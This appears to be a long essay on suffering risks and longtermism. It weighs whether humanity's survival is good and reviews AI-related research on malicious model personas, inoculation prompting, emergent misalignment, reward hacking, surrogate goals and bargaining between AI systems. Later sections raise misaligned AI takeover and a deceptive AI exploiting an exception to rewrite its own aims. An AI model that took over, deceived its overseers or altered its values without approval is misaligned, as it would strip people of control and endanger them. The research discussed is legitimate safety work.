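If humans went extinct, another species on Earth could develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years that remain, or aliens could settle the stars that humans would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this should change a pessimist's mind more than an optimist's. Pessimists, who expect humans to do harm, will probably expect whoever replaces humans to do worse, which gives them a new reason to want humans to survive. Optimists may expect some good from aliens too, in which case losing humanity matters less.

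Tomasik compares human colonisers with alien ones, assuming that humane colonists cause 0.5 units of suffering and that aliens, or human colonists who have lost control, cause 1. If humans have a 50% chance of losing control, their expansion causes 0.75 units on average. That is less than the expected suffering without human expansion only if the probability that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%.

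But a rogue AI might cause much more or much less suffering than an ordinary alien civilisation. Let h be the harm it would do, and assume that aliens are as likely to lose control to one as humans are. The condition becomes

P > (h + 0.5) / (h + 1).

If a rogue AI causes no suffering, P must still be above 50%. If h is 10, P must be above about 95%, because the danger both species share then matters far more than the difference in kindness between them.

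DiGiovanni states the condition more generally. If other colonisers would be x times as bad as humans, and would come with probability p, a pessimist should prefer human expansion only if x is greater than 1/p. He thinks even this is too favourable to humans, because the others would probably arrive later and find fewer stars within reach. In Tomasik's example, if aliens could reach only half as many stars as humans, leaving space to them would result in 0.5 units of harm even if they were certain to come, which is less than the 0.75 units from human expansion.

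These calculations assume that humans are kinder than the average alien, which nobody can check. Extinction caused by a misaligned AI is a different case, because the AI would probably colonise space itself instead of leaving it to aliens.

Humans might also find and relieve suffering that already exists beyond Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this relief could outweigh the suffering humans would cause, assuming future people spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni keeps their other assumptions but allows a ratio of at most 10 to 1, since some well-meant efforts would spread life and suffering together. That change alone reverses the result, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a ratio of 10 from a ratio of 40.

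### Not knowing whether the future is good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, examines what follows if people know little or nothing about the future's net value. It notes that the accuracy of expert political forecasts falls close to chance within about five years, and that some demographers distrust population forecasts beyond about 30 years. But well-known arguments for preventing extinction assume that people's lives will be good on average for the next 100 million to 10 billion years.

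Under complete ignorance, the preprint gives equal probability to each possible future and its mirror image, so that for every utopia there is an equally likely dystopia. The expected value of the long-term future is then zero. Preventing extinction still saves the people alive today, but this changes the cost of the work dramatically. The preprint considers a $250 billion programme to strengthen healthcare worldwide, which an earlier analysis expected to reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%. With future generations left out, the years of life at stake fall from 10^16 to

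8 billion people × 50 years = 4 × 10^11.

On five of six estimates, the programme then costs more per year of life than the $100 needed by the best global health charities.

Complete ignorance seems too strong an assumption. Experts may be unable to forecast an economy ten years ahead, but it doesn't follow that a mind in a million years is as likely to seek its own suffering as to avoid it. The preprint therefore also considers partial ignorance. It spreads the possible futures evenly, from one in which all lives are good to one in which all are bad. The good half then averages about 5 × 10^15 net years of good life, and the bad half the same number of bad ones. With a 50.1% chance of landing in the good half, the expected value is

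0.501 × 5 × 10^15 − 0.499 × 5 × 10^15 = 10^13 years.

This is 25 times the total for people now alive, enough to make the programme cheaper than the health charities on most of the estimates. The preprint concludes that the case for preventing extinction is quite robust if the future population is this large. But by the same calculation, a probability of 49.9% instead of 50.1% would give an expected loss 25 times as large as the benefit to everyone now alive. Someone who is only partly ignorant may still be unable to tell these two probabilities apart.

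Attitudes to risk can change the sign too. Consider an equal chance of a future worth 100 and one worth −50. The average is 25, so survival looks worthwhile. But a cautious person might give the worse outcome three times as much weight as the better one, and would then value the gamble at

0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 50 = −12.5.

An empty universe looks better to a cautious person because of her caution alone, even if she does not think that suffering matters more than happiness. In another version of his paper, Pettigrew argues that if longtermists are right about what is valuable and judge actions by their consequences, they should use a decision theory that is sensitive to risk. Such theories do not recommend the projects that longtermists usually favour, and some sometimes recommend hastening extinction. Many people will take that as a reason to reject one of the argument's assumptions.

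### Surviving and flourishing

Uncertainty about whether the future will be good is less of a problem for people who try to improve it than for people who try to prevent extinction. Raising the future's value by one unit helps whether that value goes from 5 to 6 or from −5 to −4. Such an improvement also helps more if humanity is more likely to survive.

MacAskill's estimate that a surviving humanity would achieve 5–10% of the possible value suggests how much room there is for improvement. Take the higher figure, and suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that extinction counts as zero. The expected value of the future is then

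0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

of what it could be. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If the future would instead average −5%, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −4% to −5%.

These figures show how much each kind of progress could achieve, but not how hard that progress would be to make. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think extinction is easier to influence. People know of specific threats this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, whereas improvements in today's values might fade long before they could affect people a million years from now.

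*Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some changes other than extinction may also be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in of values, institutions or the distribution of power is at least as likely this century as extinction. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to keep power forever. The first division of space between groups could also last if star systems are easy to defend. Governments could therefore do lasting good by temporarily banning the settlement of space, or by requiring countries to renew important treaties periodically.

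MacAskill and Assadi also show that an apparently moderate theory of value can determine whether survival is good or bad. Many people feel that a utopia confined to one solar system would already be nearly as good as possible, but that a hell could always get worse by growing larger. If hells get worse in proportion to their size, one that filled all 10^22 star systems within reach would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best possible future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation even if the probability of such a hell were only slightly above one in 10^22. Few people who share both intuitions would welcome this conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that they can hold both in this form.

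### Why pessimists still favour cooperation

Tomasik and DiGiovanni both reject the idea that someone who believes survival will lead to vast suffering should oppose survival. DiGiovanni explicitly argues against trying to make extinction more likely, especially through violence. He defends only the choice to work on something other than preventing extinction.

One reason is moral uncertainty. A person who finds suffering-focused ethics most convincing should still allow that she may be wrong, and that extinction would destroy something enormously valuable. Most moral views that include strict duties would forbid causing extinction, though they don't require everyone to work against it. DiGiovanni notes that moral uncertainty should also make classical utilitarians less confident that preventing extinction is good, because they may be giving suffering too little weight.

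Opposing space colonisation would also probably fail. Tomasik expects that somebody will develop the technology whatever critics do, and that those who continue will end up with most of the world's power. He favours a bargain in which they agree not to spread wildlife or create digital minds that suffer. To use invented numbers, a campaign against colonisation with a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing all future suffering would prevent 0.1% of it on average. A bargain with a 10% chance of reducing suffering by a fifth would prevent 2%, or 20 times as much. The colonisers would also lose little by agreeing to it.

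Tomasik compares the choice between such strategies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful programs never betrayed first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should not be the first to turn hostile, though they may stop cooperating for a while if the other side ignores their concerns. The two sides could start small. For example, if one donor plans to give $1,000 to promote space colonisation and another the same amount to oppose it, both could instead give the money to a project they both support.

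Hostility could also discredit the cause. People sometimes associate all critics of technology with the Unabomber, and some judge animal advocates by the violence of a few. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and Tomasik fears they would be less willing to listen if they came to see suffering reducers as enemies of humanity. He at first resisted Shulman's case for cooperation but later came to agree with it.

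A weakness of the bargain is that suffering reducers would give up their opposition now, while others might have to show restraint for millions of years in return. But if their opposition would almost certainly fail, they lose little by giving it up. They may also gain influence over decisions about space and digital minds that people will make long before anyone reaches another star.

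## What the worry changes in AI risk work

People who worry about nightmare futures mostly try to influence AI, because powerful AI systems may decide how a civilisation treats digital minds and distant planets. They rank projects differently from people who only want to prevent extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI could lead to a good future with 100 units of happiness, an empty universe, or a nightmare with 1,000 units of suffering. One project moves one percentage point of probability from the empty universe to the good future. Another moves a tenth of a point from the nightmare to the empty universe. At an exchange rate of 1, their expected benefits are

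0.01 × 100 = 1 and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

A classical utilitarian would value the two projects equally, while someone who uses an exchange rate of 10 would value the second ten times as much as the first. But someone who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule would see no value in the second project, because the nightmare and the empty universe are both existential catastrophes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that turn out misaligned. It prefers that such systems be indifferent rather than malicious, stay on Earth rather than settle space, and cooperate rather than fight.

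### Alignment research and partial success

General alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. It could prevent the suffering that an uncontrolled AI might cause through its workers, its simulations or its wars. DiGiovanni adds that it would leave people better able to think carefully about how to settle space.

Successful alignment work could also do harm. An AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life widely and do little about the suffering in it, and a reliable way to control AI would work for a malevolent owner too. Partial success might produce a near miss, an AI with almost the right aims. For these reasons, DiGiovanni doubts that more alignment work robustly reduces s-risks.

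The dispute over partial success depends partly on how far the field has come. In the simple model of near misses described earlier, improving the quality of the designers' methods from 20% to 30% raises the chance of a near miss from 16% to 21%, but improving it from 70% to 80% lowers that chance from 21% to 16%. Even the earlier improvement raises the chance of full success from 4% to 9%, so it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the good of success would outweigh the harm of a near miss. Someone who cares only about suffering would regret it if near misses cause more suffering than indifferent AI systems do.

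DiGiovanni also argues that alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding s-risks. Bringing the probability of misalignment close to zero may require a new way of building AI, but preventing the worst outcomes may require only rough control over a few of a system's preferences, such as whether it enjoys revenge.

### Preventing malicious AI personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to control preferences of this kind in language models. Its researchers use "persona" to mean a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, so training that strengthens one may strengthen the others. They are most concerned about sadism, spite and punitiveness. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), they have also investigated whether a model that learns to play constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, becomes spiteful in other settings.

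One of their techniques is inoculation prompting, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the trait they do not want, then remove it afterwards. In a toy example, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction had already made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training.

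Later experiments showed that inoculation can backfire. Prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the model shows the wanted traits less under ordinary prompts. The researchers reduced the first problem by also training on examples they were confident were safe, using varied prompts that did not ask for the bad trait. Even so, *A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that trying to encourage or suppress such traits may be misguided. If an AI's propensities are overdetermined, it may end up with them whatever researchers do.

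### Designs that fail harmlessly

Other proposals are meant to make failures harmless, on the assumption that some will happen. Yudkowsky calls a catastrophe much worse than extinction "hyperexistential", and argues that designers should keep AI systems far from any design that would cause one. The simplest way is to leave a full description of human values out of the system. If a sign error reversed the goals of an AI built only to design proteins, the AI would have no description of happiness to invert. But such an AI could not look after people's interests, and it could still cause suffering through indifference.

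Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, discusses several designs for AI systems with broader aims. The AI researcher Robert Miles asked whether any goal leads to good outcomes when an AI maximises it, and avoids bad ones when an AI minimises it. Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, suggested choosing two excellent worlds, B1 and B2, and setting

U(B1) = 1, U(B2) = −1, and U = 0 for every other world.

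An AI that maximises U aims for B1, and one with a reversed sign aims for B2. But every other world scores zero, whether it is pleasant or horrible. A plan with a 1% chance of B1 and a 99% chance of a hell scores 0.01, so the AI would prefer it to a guaranteed ordinary good future. Armstrong's answer therefore depends on which gambles are possible. It also fails if the designers describe B1 badly, as with the AI that has a mistaken idea of a happy mind.

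Another option is to give the AI a decoy, a harmless object that it regards as the worst thing that could exist. If its aims were accidentally reversed, it would fill the universe with that object instead of with torment. Yudkowsky rejected this idea because the AI might later remove the arbitrary addition or replace it with another. Baumann thinks this problem is solvable, for instance by making the AI also value keeping its aims unchanged.

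Armstrong has also suggested limiting how bad an AI can judge any outcome to be. A threat to torture a trillion minds would then have no more force than a threat to torture a million. But once things had reached that limit, the AI would have no reason to stop them getting worse.

### Surrogate goals

The decoy can also protect against threats between AI systems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2016 while working there, and Baumann published the first account in 2017, calling the decoy a "surrogate goal".

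In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her aims so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, the sphere harms no one.

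People cannot easily change what they care about, but designers might give an AI such a goal from the start. Suppose one AI demands 10 stars from a rival that cares about digital minds. The rival gives in 40% of the time. If it refuses, the threatener pays a cost of 1 star to torture the minds. Its average gain from the threat is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 stars.

Now suppose the rival responds in exactly the same way to a threat to make platinum spheres, which would cost the threatener 0.9 stars. The average gain becomes

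0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 3.46 stars.

The threatener slightly prefers to threaten spheres. The rival still loses 4 stars on average, but the 60% of threats that fail no longer lead to torture.

For this to work, the surrogate should hardly ever matter outside of threats. Platinum spheres meet this condition because ones of that size do not occur naturally. The surrogate should also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a single death threat would target both. It also helps if Alice considers larger spheres worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes makes a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

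Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. Afterwards she has a reason to hide the change, because anyone who learns about the sphere can use it against her. She should therefore announce the change before making it. AI systems might manage this more easily if they could inspect or simulate one another.

The hardest condition to meet is that threats stay exactly as attractive as before. If spheres become cheap, perhaps because mining improves, Alice will face more extortion. If adopting the surrogate goal makes threats less profitable, threateners may try to discourage it by punishing her, and they would target her life. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. If Alice's relatives also want her to live and each of them picks a different surrogate, Bob may go back to threatening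 her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once.

Researchers have begun trying this with language models, using prompts, further training and added software to make a model treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. These experiments test how a model responds to a threat, not whether a powerful rival would believe in the surrogate and use it.

### Bargains that leave everyone better off

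Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such changes in April 2026. The agenda addresses a danger of being able to make binding promises. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either could see that the other had done the same. The demands would then add up to 120%, and neither side could back down.

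In the agenda's example of another kind of improvement, two parties, A and B, negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B sets off the device. Both could instead keep their demands but add that if the talks fail, they will each try to take over without doomsday devices. They would still fight, but both would be better off, and they would not have to agree about what is fair. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

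If such agreements benefit everyone, intelligent AI systems might adopt them without help. The Center thinks they probably will, but worries that somebody will accidentally rule the agreements out first. For instance, developers might adopt a prudent-sounding rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all the humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would have little downside.

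The work has risks of its own. An AI that expects a safety net may demand more, just as insured people sometimes take less care, and its rivals may then refuse to take part. Efforts to stop AI systems from making hasty commitments could also delay helpful ones. The Center therefore plans to look for clear mistakes in how current models reason about bargaining, rather than try to make them bargain more gently in general.

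Cooperation between AI companies could help too. DiGiovanni notes that companies in a race have little incentive to pay for protection against rare disasters, since it does not make their products better at ordinary tasks. Companies working separately may also train AI systems that bargain by incompatible standards of fairness.

### Keeping malevolent people from control

A well-aligned AI does not protect people from an owner who wants them to suffer. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies strengthen their security against hackers and set up checks and balances, so that no single person can take control of a powerful system. He thinks it may be easier to prevent s-risks from malevolent humans than to influence AI systems, whose behaviour may be much harder to predict.

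Screening people for dangerous traits is difficult. *What is malevolence?* points out that these traits are a matter of degree, that people with them may also hold moral convictions, and that stigma makes it hard to think about them objectively. The traits are also rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, a test that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 9 dangerous people and 99 harmless ones. Ambitious rivals could also use such a test against each other.

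Checks and balances do not require anyone to identify the dangerous people. For example, changing an AI's basic instructions could require the agreement of three people chosen independently. If 1% of people would abuse that power, the chance that all three would abuse it is one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because malevolent leaders tend to choose their own colleagues. Such checks could also slow an honest response to an emergency.

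### Protecting digital minds

Rules about how people treat AI systems address the suffering that a civilisation might cause as a by-product. Companies have taken a few early steps. In 2025 Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models, gave two versions of Claude the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and promised to preserve its publicly released models. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude that leaves open whether the model has moral status.

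These measures are cheap, and worthwhile if there is even a small chance that the models can feel. But they mainly cover systems that talk to people, and would do nothing for a subroutine that doesn't. A company might also use them to reassure the public while running millions of other systems without protection. And a model's request to end a conversation may only be an imitation of human distress.

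A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. This would avoid the risk that people give up their own interests for machines that feel nothing, or that programs that can be copied quickly outvote humans. But it would also make digital minds harder to protect if better evidence of sentience appeared later.

### Widening moral concern

Laws and company policies will probably not last unless enough people care about the beings they protect. DiGiovanni observes that an s-risk can happen only if those with most of the power are not motivated enough to prevent it. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, or to give more weight to severe suffering, might therefore reduce many s-risks, including ones nobody has thought of. Arguments against retribution for its own sake could reduce the risk of extreme punishment.

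Greater concern for digital minds or wild animals can increase suffering if it leads people to value those lives in themselves and create more of them. Suppose a civilisation would otherwise create a trillion minds, 1% of them miserable. If greater concern cut that share to 0.4% but tripled the population, there would be 12 billion miserable minds instead of 10 billion. An AI that learned to care about a wider range of beings could also harm more of them in a near miss, where its values are almost but not quite right.

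Campaigns for one set of values may provoke campaigns for the opposite set, wasting both sides' efforts. DiGiovanni also worries about converts who, acting on a crude picture of the world, try to minimise suffering by any means. He recommends arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they ended up disagreeing, and a careful version of suffering-focused ethics that discourages drastic action.

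Changing political institutions is a less direct approach. If parties and countries compromise more, even a minority that cares about powerless beings may win some protection for them. This approach seems less likely to backfire, but it would take time, so it is most useful if no AI system or government is about to permanently determine the future.

### What the organisations work on

Few people work mainly on these problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, began in 2013 with only volunteers. Its *Transparency* page lists expenses of $28,422 for 2014. Its funders now include individual donors, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In late 2025 the center was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and hoped to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community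 coordinator.

Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work falls under the two agendas on personas and bargaining. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the personas agenda is narrowing to malevolent personas, and that "very limited capacity" is slowing the bargaining agenda. Of the Center's eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas, one on bargaining and one on s-risk strategy. To find more researchers, the Center planned a four-week online course on safe Pareto improvements for that August.

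According to DiGiovanni, the Center for Reducing Suffering works on the philosophy of suffering-focused ethics and on political changes that could encourage compromise, such as reducing polarisation.

Forethought studies how to handle very rapid AI progress and does not focus on suffering. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) includes plans to work with AI companies on safeguards against seizures of power, find practical steps towards near-best futures, and scope out policy work on space governance. Forethought also wanted to explore deals with AI systems that might make a misaligned one less likely to attempt a takeover. Several of these projects could reduce the risk of a nightmare future, though Forethought mostly argues for them on other grounds.

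### Too improbable, too hard or too uncertain

Critics can say that the scenarios are too improbable to deserve much attention. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, that there is no direct evidence for them, and that most agents would rather use resources for something other than causing suffering. But he replies that technology is giving powerful agents the means to cause far more suffering. They would need only a reason to use those means, even if they did not want suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that some prominent effective altruists have expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, and argues that nobody has enough evidence for such an extreme ratio.

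That is a fair criticism of extreme confidence, but it does not show that the risk is large enough to compete with other work. In the example at the start of this section, if the nightmare had a probability of only 0.01%, even a project that removed the risk completely would be worth

0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1,

a tenth as much as the project that made a good future more likely. At an exchange rate of 10, the two would be equal. So a low probability is a strong objection for a classical utilitarian and a much weaker one for someone with suffering-focused views.

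The work may also be too difficult, although Althaus and Gloor argue that avoiding the worst outcomes should be easier than reaching the best, because a utopia needs many things to go right at once. DiGiovanni suggests looking for lasting states that the world might soon enter, such as rule by an AI with fixed goals, and steering towards the better ones. This requires predictions about the next few decades instead of the next million years. If even that is too hard, people can write down what they know about the causes of s-risks for better-informed successors, though these successors may have little time to act.

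The most serious objection is that nobody can tell whether a given project does more good than harm. Alignment, moral advocacy and bargaining research could each backfire, and their effects on distant civilisations might outweigh every effect we can foresee. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have developed this objection themselves. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues propose ignoring the consequences we are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. In one version, we set aside every being for whom we cannot tell which option is better, and choose what is best for the others. They argue that this favours helping beings in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

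The Center has responded by studying when its proposals would be safe to carry out. It looks for ways they could backfire and for signs that it is time to act. Much of this research is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. This caution makes some mistakes less likely, but it cannot help with effects that nobody has imagined. Someone who thinks those effects outweigh the foreseeable ones has good reason to donate to help farmed animals instead.

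### Shared work and competing priorities

Much of the useful work may happen without anyone worrying about nightmare futures. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the Center's work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting also helps against reward hacking. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. It recommends putting good examples of AI characters into the training data, which someone worried about sadistic AI would also want.

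Both groups also have reason to support better security, less racing between companies and safeguards against coups. This overlap makes cooperation easier, but it weakens the argument that s-risk work is neglected. DiGiovanni accepts that a problem is a priority for suffering reducers only if others would probably not solve it anyway. By that test, an extra researcher may now do more good working on bargaining between AI systems than on personas, though work on bargaining would do less good if AI systems would adopt safe Pareto improvements without help.

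The two groups compete for a small number of people and donors. Daniel Tan, an empirical researcher at the Center, left on sabbatical in May 2026 to work with Arcadia Impact's alignment team and may stay there. A donor who cares only about extinction has little reason to fund work on surrogate goals, which would not stop a single indifferent AI from killing everyone.

They can also disagree about what AI companies should do. Someone trying to prevent extinction may want to strictly ban AI systems from changing their own values, while someone worried about threats may want an exception for surrogate goals. The exception could save vast numbers of minds from torture in a war between AI systems, but a deceptive AI might use it as an excuse to rewrite its other aims.
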